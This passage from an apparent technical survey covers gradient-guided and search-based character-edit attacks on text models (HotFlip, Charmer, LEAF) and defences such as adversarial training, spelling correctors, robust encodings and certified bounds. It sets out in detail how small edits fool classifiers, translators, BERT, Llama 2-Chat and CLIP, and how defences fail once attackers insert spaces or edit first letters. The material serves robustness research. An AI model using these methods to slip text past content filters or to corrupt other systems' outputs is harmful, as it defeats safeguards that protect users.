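- **How much of the rest had to survive?** A rate based on the BLEU ratio means little without its $\alpha$. Thresholds on the source matter too: in *TransFool* (2023), the success rate falls as the required similarity to the original rises.
- **Which sentences are in the denominator?** Ebrahimi and colleagues divide by the whole test set. Under their stricter rule, Wu and colleagues include only cases where the translator had got the target word right to begin with.
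- **How did random edits do under the same rule?** In Wu and colleagues' first test, they beat a gradient-guided attack.
- **Who judged the meaning?** An automatic score is no substitute for readers. *destroR* (2025), a set of attacks on Bangla language models, comes with the warning that its similarity measure can overrate very short texts, and that only a human study could confirm that the successful attacks keep the meaning.

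## What the attacks showed about character-aware architectures

Ebrahimi and colleagues trace the success of their attacks to the part of the network that turns letters into word vectors. Their argument has four steps, the last of which they leave implicit:

1. A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed list and gives every string outside the list the same "unknown" vector. A character encoder has no list, so it computes a vector for any string, including "loral" and "mooP".
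2. The space of word vectors is therefore dense, because the vectors of countless misspellings lie among those of the real words.
3. In such a space, one edit can carry a word into another word's neighbourhood.
4. The later layers never see the letters. They receive only the vector, so they act on the wrong word.

With an alphabet of 70 characters, "local" has 5 × 69 = 345 possible flips. A word-level model treats nearly all the resulting strings as the same unknown word, so an attacker can remove "local" from the text but can't choose what takes its place. A character encoder turns these strings into up to 345 different vectors, and the attacker can pick the most harmful one. Kim and colleagues wanted the encoder to handle strings it had never seen, such as "looooook", and the weakness comes from that ability.

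### Where an edited word lands

To support the third step, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the vectors that leave the highway layers and looked for the real words whose vectors point in the most similar direction:

| Edit | Kind | Nearest words after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| local → loral | flip | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk → taln | flip | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| Alps → llps | flip | lips, laps, legs, slips |
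| past → pas!t | insertion | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| you → yoTu | insertion | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| ships → hips | deletion | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| actor → actr | deletion | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered → owered | deletion | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

Most of the new neighbours are spelled like the edited string but are unrelated in meaning to the original word. In Kim and colleagues' model, the highway layers had moved "you" close to "we", but the edited string "yoTu" ends up among names like "Tutu" and "Hutu". The highway layers were trained on real words, so spelling may be almost the only information they can use for an unfamiliar string.

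The filters in this classifier are six characters wide, so every window that covers all of "local" contains the edited letter. A single flip in a short word therefore changes much of what the filters respond to.

Ebrahimi considers deletions more benign because they often preserve a word's prefix or tense. For example, "actr" is close to "acting" and "actress". This fits the classifier results, where deletions fooled the network less often than flips and needed more edits.

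The table shows that the original word can drop out of the five nearest neighbours after an edit, but not how often this happens. Ebrahimi and colleagues included only edits that had this effect, and they don't report what share of all edits do.

Ebrahimi's dissertation also compares HotFlip's edits with random ones. He measured the average squared distance between a word's vector before and after an edit, both at the output of the convolution and at the output of the highway layers. HotFlip's edits moved the vector much further.

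This supports the idea that a single edit can move a word a long way, but it weakens the argument that a crowded space is enough to cause errors. If it were, random edits should also cause many errors, yet they hardly ever fooled the news classifier. Most misspellings seem to stay close enough to the original word not to change the prediction, and the attack works by finding the exceptions.

The large distances also result partly from how HotFlip chooses its edits. A word affects the loss only through its vector, so an edit chosen for its strong effect on the loss will usually move that vector a lot. The same would be true of any network that computes word vectors. Neither the table nor the distance measurements include a model without a character encoder, so they can't show that character encoders are worse in this respect.

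The fourth step would be easy to test by replacing "local" with "moral" in a story and checking whether the classifier gives the same wrong answer as it does for "loral". Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report such a test. Their translation examples offer some hints, because the output can show which word the model treated the edited string as. When "Kapitän Hofmann" (Captain Hofmann) became "KapiLän Hofmann", the English contained "Kabila John", and "Kabila" resembles the edited string. But when "Buches" (book) became "Bnches", the English contained "pot", which resembles neither the original word nor the edited one.

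The encoder alone can't explain how much damage character edits do. Ebrahimi used the same kind of encoder for classification and translation, but random edits did far more damage to the translations. He suggests that translation is more sensitive because the model has to produce a complex output instead of a single label.

### Swapping whole words

Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran HotFlip on a word-level classifier, Yoon Kim's 2014 convolutional network. It labeled sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The scoring formula is the same, but each one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and a flip replaces one word with another.

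Changing "good" to "bad" in a review should change the answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues added rules to protect the meaning:

- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings had to exceed 0.8.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The attacker couldn't replace very common words such as "the", because the result is often ungrammatical.
- The new word couldn't be another form of the old one.

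Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. Some are odd. Replacing "good" with the even more positive "terrific" changed the model's answer for one very negative review, as did replacing "nice" with "wonderful" in another. They conclude that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

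The gap between this 2% and the success rate of over 90% on the news classifier doesn't show that word-level models are more robust, because the two attacks followed very different rules. The attacker on the news classifier could change up to 10% of the characters, subject mainly to the rule against known words. The word-level attacker made at most two replacements and had to satisfy four restrictions. The task, the texts and the rest of the network were different too.

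Later attacks with looser rules did far better on film reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several of them on BERT with SST-2, a version of the same data. TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, succeeded on 95.2% of the sentences. A gradient-based attack from 2021, which learns a probability for each possible replacement and samples from them, succeeded on 83.4%. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) reports 98.4% for the same attack, model and dataset. On AG's News, the gap between the two papers is even wider, with 42.1% and 98.6%. They probably used different settings and separately trained copies of BERT. Because results for one attack on one dataset can differ this much, a 2% figure on its own is very weak evidence of how robust word-level models are.

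Many of the edited texts behind the high success rates no longer mean the same thing as the originals. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a report that 56.5% of the examples from TextGrad, another gradient-based attack on words, changed the meaning. Morris and colleagues likewise found that stricter rules eliminated most of a synonym attack's successes.

The 2% therefore mostly reflects tight rules. But an attacker limited to harmless edits also has fewer options with words than with letters, because a text usually has many letters that one can change without confusing the reader and few words that one can replace without altering the meaning.

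The better comparison would be to misspell words in the input of a word-level classifier. The model would treat each misspelled word as "unknown" and have to classify the text without it. That could also cause errors, since a football story is harder to recognise without "quarterback". Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't include this test, so their experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from the character encoder and how much from losing important words.

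### Subword models fail too

If the character encoder made models vulnerable to changed letters, a model without one should withstand them. BERT and most other language models use subwords, so they are a good test of this claim, although HotFlip can't score character edits on them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid the problem with Charmer, the gradient-free search described earlier. To treat all edits alike, Charmer writes "Hello" with empty slots around every letter, as "\_H\_e\_l\_l\_o\_". Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's slot is a deletion, and replacing a letter is a flip. A text of $n$ characters has $2n+1$ slots.

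Charmer also uses a different loss from HotFlip. For a text $S$ with correct class $y$, and with $f_c(S)$ as the model's score for class $c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(S, y) = \max_{c \neq y} f_c(S) - f_y(S),$$

the score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct one. The attack has succeeded once this difference is above zero. Unlike HotFlip's loss, it doesn't flatten out when the model is confident.

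The limit was 20 edits for AG's News and 10 for the other tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type:

| Task | BERT: success rate | BERT: average edits | RoBERTa: success rate | RoBERTa: average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topic) | 98.5% | 3.68 | 96.9% | 3.73 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 100% | 1.47 | 99.5% | 1.76 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 100% | 1.14 | 100% | 1.17 |
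| QNLI (sentence pairs) | 97.7% | 1.94 | 97.9% | 2.20 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 97.0% | 1.55 | 97.2% | 1.61 |

An attack counts as successful here if it causes any wrong label. Many attacks needed only one edit. Successful attacks on SST-2 averaged 1.47 edits, and since each takes at least one, a single edit must have been enough for at least 53% of the sentences. By the same reasoning, one edit was enough for at least 86% of the MNLI pairs.

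Some of these successes may be invalid. Charmer as described has no rule against producing real words, and in a short sentence a single letter can change the correct answer. In the MNLI task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, so turning "cat" into "car" could make the model's new answer correct. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also accept attacks that destroy a word if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning.

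The SST-2 attack on BERT still succeeded 96.7% of the time, with 1.86 edits on average, under strict limits meant to keep each word readable. The attacker could edit each word only once, using only lowercase English letters, and couldn't change a word's first or last letter or edit words shorter than four letters. An edit could still turn one real word into another, but the limits make it hard to attribute the results to unreadable text.

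The attack also worked on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 language model that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used as a classifier by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Running such a model takes a lot of compute, so they first masked one token at a time to find the most important tokens, then applied the faster version of Charmer only within those. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of the SST-2 sentences, 93.5% of the QNLI pairs and 97.1% of the RTE pairs, with at most 2.6 edits on average. The model is now several generations old, so these rates don't show how a current one would do.

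Subword models can therefore be as easy to fool with a few character edits as the CharCNN-LSTM was. The two attacks searched differently, so comparing their results can't establish which kind of model is weaker. HotFlip needed about eight edits in a 200-character news story, more than twice Charmer's average, but it relied on gradient estimates and had to make the classifier at least 50% confident in a wrong label. Charmer checks the true loss and stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

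Liu and colleagues' gradient-guided attack on subword pieces did worse than Charmer in the same tests. Against BERT on AG's News, it succeeded on 86.7% of the stories, with an average Levenshtein distance of 15.7. It took 174 seconds per story, compared with Charmer's 9. A tester who had only this attack would have thought BERT much harder to fool with small edits than it is.

The argument from density may also explain why subword models fail. It starts from a contrast between character encoders and word-level models, which map all unknown strings to one vector. Subword models don't do this either, because they can split almost any string into known pieces, as they do with "bosfon". Different misspellings produce different pieces, so the attacker again has many outcomes to choose from. If the argument is right, it applies to every model that can represent unfamiliar strings, not only character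 encoders.

### Random noise favours models that read characters

Tests with random misspellings go further and suggest that reading characters or bytes (an ordinary English letter takes one byte) makes a model more robust. Belinkov and Bisk found a hint of this in 2017, when keyboard noise hurt the subword translator even more than the one with a character encoder.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) explains why random letters degrade the performance of subword models. It compares nine models that turn sentences into vectors, measuring how well the similarity between two vectors matched human ratings as noise increased. The share of the original score that remained was close to $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of words removed or characters replaced. In all nine models, $k$ was about 1.5 for removed words, and it ranged from 5.7 to 8.7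 for replaced characters.

At a rate of 10%, the models keep about 86% of their score when words are missing, but only 42% to 57% when characters are wrong. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokenizer, which splits a misspelled word into different pieces. At equal rates, character noise changed the token sequence four to ten times as much as removing words did.

At the same rate, however, character noise affects more words than word-level noise does. If each character has a 10% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word has a $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ probability of staying intact, so the noise changes about 41% of such words. Removing 41% of the words would leave about $e^{-1.5 \cdot 0.41} \approx 54\%$ of the score, which is within the range for character noise. A randomly misspelled word therefore lowers these models' scores about as much as a missing word, or somewhat more.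 Tao and colleagues also report that a model with a character-level core stayed robust to character noise even when they trained it with the same objective as the others.

Most comparisons between existing models are hard to interpret because the models differ in size and training data as well as in their tokenizers. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, so that only the tokenizers differed. Native speakers then altered simple questions in five languages as real users might, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s".

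The byte-level model was substantially more robust than the models with standard subword tokenizers, although it trained on less text. It trained on about 100 gigabytes, compared with 471 for one of the subword models, because every model trained on the same number of tokens and a byte holds less text than a subword token. A model with TokenMonster, a tokenizer that looks ahead before splitting text, was also robust. TokenMonster uses a vocabulary of longer pieces, so robustness doesn't require reading single bytes.

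*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the design most relevant to the 2018 argument. A small network reads the bytes of each word and computes one vector for it. A much larger network then processes the word vectors, and a third spells out the next word. The first two parts follow the same plan as the CharCNN-LSTM, with transformers in place of convolutions and LSTMs. By the argument from density, this model should be especially vulnerable to character edits.

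Neitemeier and colleagues compared a hierarchical model with subword models that needed the same amount of computation, at three sizes up to about 7 billion parameters. They shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of multiple-choice questions, or put the whole question in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy under every kind of noise and at every size. When the questions were in capitals, the subword model's accuracy dropped three times as much. In one example, the hierarchical model continued "The quick brwon" with "fox jumps over the lazy dog", while the subword model continued with "-out of the 1980s".

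Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, found a similar advantage for computer code. They rewrote programming problems without changing the task, by renaming functions, changing the layout, altering the syntax or paraphrasing the description. A model had to solve all five variants of a problem for it to count. These are the results for models with 7 billion parameters:

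| Model | Solved, original problems | Solved, worst of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads subword tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Reads bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Reads bytes, trained mostly on tokens | 32.9% | 19.1% |

The third row gives the fairest comparison because that model did exactly as well as the subword model on the original problems. But most of its advantage came from changes in layout, which are quite different from misspelled words.

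*Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) also tested byte-level models on text with deleted and repeated characters, but the results add little here. The paper tested no subword model for comparison, and the byte-level models answered only 26% to 30% of the four-choice questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%.

### The missing worst-case test

None of these studies used gradients to search for the most harmful edits. Tao and colleagues state that they study random noise and that edits crafted against a particular model behave differently. Zheng and colleagues come closest to a worst case by counting the worst of five variants, but an attacker editing a 200-character text can choose from thousands of single edits.

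A model can withstand random character edits and still be very vulnerable to gradient-guided ones, as Ebrahimi's news classifier was. The byte-level and hierarchical models may have the same weakness, or they may be harder to attack. No one appears to have published a gradient-guided attack with character edits on either kind of model that would settle the question.

HotFlip's method should work on byte-level models with few changes. These models have a one-hot vector with 256 entries at every position, so one backward pass over 200 English characters gives 51,200 slopes. Accented letters usually take two bytes, so the attacker would have to discard edits that leave an invalid sequence. The first network in Neitemeier and colleagues' model handles each word separately, as the CharCNN-LSTM does, so insertions would be easier to score there than in a model that reads the text as a single row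 of bytes.

A failed gradient attack wouldn't prove much, since its loss estimates might be poor for these networks. Charmer would be a better basis for comparing architectures because it runs on all of them and uses true losses. The fourteen TokSuite models would suit such a test. One could train each to classify news stories, attack them all with the same budget and rules, and compare how many edits it takes to fool each one.

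## Defending a model: training, spelling correction and proof

It is still unclear which architecture best withstands gradient-guided edits, so a developer protecting a model will usually keep its architecture and defend the model another way. The main options are to train the model on attacked texts, correct the spelling before the model runs, and build the model so that a few edits provably can't change its answer.

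### Training a classifier on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data and makes new ones as the model changes. For their news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Take a batch of training stories with their correct topics.
2. Run the current model forward and backward on them to get a slope for every possible character in every slot.
3. In each story, make the highest-scoring flips all at once, up to 20% of the characters.
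4. Add the altered stories to the batch, with the original topics as the correct answers.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the whole batch, and go on to the next one.

Attacks prepared in advance would soon lose their effect, because the model would learn to withstand those particular edits while others became more harmful. In symbols, the training tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\, J_\theta(x,y) + \max_{x'} J_\theta(x',y) \Big],$$

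where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x'$ for any text the attacker could make from $x$. Steps 2 and 3 are a quick approximation of the inner maximum.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-shot edits in training because they are fast. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass per story. The attack adds a second pair of passes and learning from the altered story adds a third, which is consistent with the threefold training time they report for their translators. An attack using a beam search of width 10 with 20 edits would need about 200 pairs of passes per story instead of one. This would have been impractical for the classifier, which trained on 108,000 stories and saw each up to 25 times. Ebrahimi and colleagues also left out insertions and deletions because these take longer to score, and they tested the trained classifier against flips only.

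They compared this training with two alternatives. One adds random flips to the training stories. The other, which they adapted from a 2017 method by Miyato and colleagues, follows the gradient but shifts the characters' embeddings by small amounts, so the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real character. They then attacked each classifier with the full beam search on all 7,600 test stories, counting any wrong label as a success:

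| Training | Error on clean stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With shifted embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Random flips hardly ever fooled this classifier, so training on them taught it little. Training on the shifted embeddings helped more, although they don't correspond to text an attacker could type. Training on real flips chosen by the gradient helped most, raising accuracy under attack from about 2% to 28% if the attack success rate covers only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly.

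The trained classifier also did slightly better on clean text. It gained 0.62 percentage points, or about 47 of 7,600 stories. Some of that gain may be luck, because Ebrahimi and colleagues give only one figure per method, but the training doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a 69% success rate is still far too high. They attribute it mainly to training the classifier on one-shot edits but testing it against a beam search. Researchers working on images had also found that the strongest attacks were too slow to train on but could break models trained on weaker ones. The training did make the attack harder, as Ebrahimi's dissertation shows in a plot of the number of flips by story length, where the attacker needed more flips against the trained classifier.

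The true figure may be worse than 69%, because a gradient-guided search misses some attacks, as it did on Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained film-review classifier. Training against a gradient-guided attack can teach a model to resist harmful edits, but it can also make the gradient less useful for finding them. A test that uses the same gradient can't distinguish between these two effects.

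### Training a translator on attacked texts

For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed every word once, using flips, insertions, deletions and swaps in a mix matched to real human errors. These four kinds of edit accounted for 64% of the collected errors in Czech, 70% in French and 80% in German. Single swaps were the rarest kind in all three languages.

They trained one translator with gradient-chosen edits and another with random edits in the same proportions. A third followed Belinkov and Bisk's best recipe, a combination of human errors, keyboard typos and scrambled words. The mixed model, which the paper calls an ensemble, took half its altered sentences from the gradient-guided attack and half from human errors and scrambled words. These are the BLEU scores for French to English:

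| Training | Clean | Human errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Human errors, typos and scrambling | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
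| Mixed | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Under the gradient-guided attack, the ordinary translator scores 5.36, the noise-trained one 7.08 and the gradient-trained one 31.94. The translators trained on random and gradient-chosen edits can be compared directly, because they saw the same kinds of edit in the same proportions. The gradient-trained translator handles random edits as well as the one trained on them (32.72 against 32.62), but the translator trained on random edits scores only 13.60 under the gradient-guided attack. Training on the most damaging edits seems to protect against milder ones too. The gradient-trained translator also improves on human errors, from 19.17 to 23.65, without having seen any in training.

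The gradient-trained translator does badly only on scrambled words, where it scores 7.78. Training with one edit per word prepares it poorly for words whose letters are all in the wrong order. The mixed model scores 34.42 on them. Few French words are anagrams of each other, so a model trained on scrambled words can learn to recognise them by their letters, regardless of order. The mixed model has the best average over the six tests, though it does slightly worse than the gradient-trained one on keyboard typos and gradient-chosen edits.

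Gradient-guided training also raised the translation models' scores under attack, from 5.50 to 26.51 for German and from 5.93 to 19.42 for Czech. The score on clean text stayed at 31.81 for German and fell by less than a point for Czech. The models needed clean sentences as well as attacked ones in training to keep a good clean score, although studies of images had suggested that attacked examples alone could be enough.

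However, the test favours the gradient-trained translator because it uses the same one-shot attack and the same mix of edits as in training. The classifier was tested against a stronger attack than the one used in its training, and most of the attacks on it still succeeded. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no greedy or beam search against the trained translators, and no attempt to remove or replace a chosen word.

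The noise-trained translators also had a harder starting point. The attacker edited clean sentences for the ordinary, gradient-trained and mixed models, but for the others it edited sentences that already contained the kind of noise the model had trained on. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider this fair because each model starts from familiar text, but it means that the translator with a score of 7.08 faced both that noise and the attacker's edits. It handles the noise alone well, so the harder start probably explains only part of the gap to 31.94. The results would have been easier to interpret if every attack had started from clean text.

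### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector repairs the text before classification, without changing the classifier. An attacker can then target the corrector too, by looking for misspellings that it repairs wrongly. Ordinary spelling checkers are not much help. Belinkov and Bisk's translation models remained vulnerable even with one in place.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a small network to correct misspellings. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and an unordered count of the letters in between. For "beautiful", that is a "b", an "l", and the letters a, e, f, i, t, u and u. The misspelling "beuatiful" has the same representation, so swapping inner letters doesn't change the network's input. An LSTM then processes the sentence in both directions and predicts the correct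 word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained the network by misspelling words in film reviews and having it reconstruct the originals.

The network can only output words from a list of 10,000, and it answers "unknown" for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling these cases. The corrector can pass the word on as it stands, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or ask a second network that knows 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews. To compare them, they misspelled nearly every word of four or more letters and counted the share of words that came out wrong:

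| Corrector | Wrong words |
|---|---|
| After the Deadline, a free spelling checker | 11.2% |
| New network, unknown words replaced by "a" | 10.6% |
| New network, unknown words passed on | 10.2% |
| New network, unknown words sent to the second network | 6.9% |

They then placed the corrector in front of BERT, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. BERT was right about 90.3% of the clean reviews. A single edit, found by trying every allowed one, cut this to 45.8%, and the corrector brought it back to 75%. Pruthi and colleagues also compared the corrector with adversarial training:

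| One edit allowed | Accuracy with adversarial training | Accuracy with the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of two inner letters | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Deletion of an inner letter | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Insertion of an inner letter | 50.0% | 78.0% |

The corrector does best on swaps, as expected from the way it represents words. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the swap attack from 64.1% to only 69.2%, a much smaller gain than Ebrahimi and colleagues got for translation. But the attacker in this test tried every allowed edit, while the attacker in the translation test relied on the gradient.

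A more accurate corrector doesn't always give better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Take all $n$ misspelled versions of a sentence $s$, run the corrector on each, and count the different inputs $u(s)$ that reach the classifier. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over sentences of } \frac{u(s)}{n}.$$

A spelling corrector should make few errors and also give few different outputs. Suppose an attacker can misspell a rare word in 100 ways and the corrector recognises none of them. If the corrector passes the misspellings on unchanged to a classifier that reads characters, the attacker can pick whichever of the 100 inputs works best. A corrector that replaces each misspelling with "a" makes slightly more errors in the table above, but the classifier then receives the same input every time, so the attacker has no choice of inputs.

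Pruthi and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the HotFlip paper, which bears on the argument about dense word vectors. They misspelled the input of classifiers that read whole words, characters, both, or subword pieces. Two edits per sentence were enough to reduce accuracy to chance, but the character and subword models were more vulnerable than the word-level model. For adversarially chosen edits, this supports Ebrahimi and colleagues' explanation, although models that read characters or bytes are often more robust to random edits.

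### Robust encodings and the rules they depend on

Jones, Jia and colleagues pushed sensitivity much lower in *Robust Encodings* (2020). They use a fixed function to group words into clusters, and the classifier receives only the cluster of each word. If a word and its likely misspellings fall into the same cluster, the misspellings make no difference. Even when some misspellings fall into other clusters, all the permitted typos in a sentence produce only a small set of encodings. A tester can run the classifier on all of them and compute the exact worst case, which is infeasible when each typo gives a new input. However, the classifier loses some information because it can't distinguish between words in the same cluster.

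Both defences rely on assumptions about the attacker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested them with Charmer, their gradient-free attack, on BERT and the SST-2 film reviews. They first gave the attacker the five rules that the designers of the defences had assumed, then dropped one rule at a time. The figures are the shares of correctly judged reviews that the attack, with up to 10 edits, made BERT misjudge:

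| What the attacker may do | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all five rules | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Also edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Also edit words of fewer than four letters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Also edit the last letter of a word | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Also edit the first letter of a word | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Also go beyond lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
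| Ignore all five rules | 100% | 100% |

Robust encodings lower BERT's accuracy on clean reviews from 92.43% to 83.94%, but they preserve nearly all of that 83.94% when the attack obeys all five rules. The same attack leaves an undefended BERT with about 3%. Without the rule on lowercase letters, the defended model's accuracy under attack falls below 2%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that both defences assume attackers can't insert or delete spaces. A space splits one word into two, so a defence that works word by word may no longer recognise the original word. Attackers can easily break this assumption. People who want to get an insult past a filter already put dots and spaces into words, as the early attacks on Google's Perspective API did.

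Invalid examples can't account for the jump of 97 percentage points from dropping a single rule. The rules are meant to keep each word readable, and some of Charmer's successes may be invalid, as explained earlier, but that objection applies to individual examples.

The word recogniser does worse in this test than in Pruthi and colleagues' own, even when the attacker follows all five rules. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of edits allowed, which was one in Pruthi and colleagues' main results and up to ten in Charmer's. Pruthi and colleagues also let the attacker replace a character only with one from a neighbouring key. When the attacker ignores all the rules, the recogniser seems to make BERT slightly easier to fool. Charmer needed 1.28 edits on average with the recogniser and 1.47 without it. A corrector can replace a misspelled word with an entirely different one,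 which may do more damage than the misspelling.

### Adversarial training for newer models

Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded that correctors give a false sense of security and that adversarial training is more promising. They trained BERT on SST-2 with Charmer as the attacker, allowing one edit per review, and repeated the training from five random starting points. For comparison, they trained it with TextGrad, which uses gradients to replace words:

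| Training | Accuracy on clean reviews | Success of one character edit | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer cut the success rate of a one-character attack from 64.02% to 20.34%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about five points, but accuracy under attack rose from about 33% to 69%. Training on character edits gave no protection against word replacement, or the reverse, so a developer who expects both kinds of attack has to train for both.

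These figures come from tests that allowed one edit, the same limit as in training. With up to ten edits, Charmer succeeded against the ordinary model every time. The 20% success rate with one edit does not show how the trained model would do against three or four.

Training with Charmer is slow because the number of texts it tries grows with sentence length. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a faster method called LEAF. They used LEAF to protect CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors so that a picture's vector is close to that of its description. Image search and image generators often rely on CLIP's text encoder, so a typo that moves a caption's vector can change which pictures people get.

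For each caption, LEAF's attacker picks 50 positions at random, tries a space at each, and keeps the position where the space does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. It therefore tests 100 texts per caption, whatever the caption's length, and the computer can process a whole batch of captions in two rounds. LEAF took 3.2 seconds to attack 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer at its usual setting and 15 seconds for its fast version. Encoders trained with the three attacks were almost equally robust, with accuracies of 59.8%, 60.2% and 60.2% under a one-edit attack.

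Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{S_i'} \big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \big\rVert^2,$$

where $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original text encoder, $f_\theta$ the one in training, $S_i$ a caption and $S_i'$ the same caption after one edit. The new encoder learns to give a misspelled caption the vector that the old encoder gave the correct one. This needs no labels, and because the vectors for clean text hardly move, developers can put the new encoder into an existing image generator without retraining the rest.

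Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested CLIP on classifying AG's News stories, without training it for that task. When the attacker could make one edit, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to about 63%. Accuracy on clean stories fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. In image search with two edits per query, the right picture came first for 40% of queries with LEAF, compared with 31% without it. They also tested an image generator on five captions with two edits each. The original system produced completely different pictures for two of the captions. With the LEAF encoders, all five pictures resembled the intended ones, though some details were wrong, such as the number of objects.

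Using one random edit per caption instead of a search raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the full method's gain of 18.7. Random edits helped much more here than in the HotFlip paper. One difference is that LEAF's test allowed a single edit, while HotFlip's attacker could change a tenth of the story.

LEAF also provides evidence for the rule against creating known words. When the attacker could turn one English word into another during training, CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, the loss was much smaller, and the encoder became about as robust as without it. CLIP recognises an object by comparing the photograph with captions like "a photo of a cat", so an encoder that has learned to treat "cat" and "car" as the same word will confuse the two captions and mislabel photographs. The same effect may have contributed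 to BERT's five-point loss of accuracy when trained with Charmer, which had no such rule.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text and image encoders separately and did not test attacks that edit the text and the image together. They note that the model may still be vulnerable to such attacks.

### Proving that no edit works

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a proof has to cover every text within the edit budget. Beyond one or two edits, there are usually too many texts to check one by one.

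Huang and colleagues used interval bounds to avoid checking every combination. The idea is to replace each number inside the network with a range that certainly contains it, then calculate with the ranges. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b + 4$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 1 and 2. The lowest possible result is $0 - 6 + 4 = -2$ and the highest is $2 - 3 + 4 = 3$. If the next step sets negative numbers to zero, the range becomes 0 to 3. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the new lower and upper limits are

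$$l' = W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b, \qquad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. At the end, the tester looks at the correct class's lead over each other class. If the lower limit of every lead is above zero, no permitted edit can change the answer.

The ranges are usually too wide, because the method lets $a$ and $b$ take their worst values together even if no single text produces both. This is a severe problem for text, because if any character can appear in any position, the input ranges cover every text of that length and the method can't prove anything.

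Huang and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements by neighbouring keys and began calculating ranges later in the network. They ran the first layers on every text with one typo, noted the lowest and highest values after pooling, and widened those ranges to allow for more typos. With so few permitted replacements, they needed to run at most 722 texts for a story from AG's News.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to extend the method to insertions and deletions so they could compare it with their own. A single story now had up to 85,686 variants, and widening the ranges to cover further edits was no longer valid, so the method could handle only one edit. Even then, it was slower than checking the model's answer on every variant.

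Their own method, LipsLev, needs only one forward pass. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change when its input changes. LipsLev measures the change in the input by Levenshtein distance. Let $g(S)$ be the correct class's lead over some other class for a text $S$. If $G$ is a Lipschitz constant for this lead, then

$$|g(S) - g(S')| \le G \cdot d(S, S')$$

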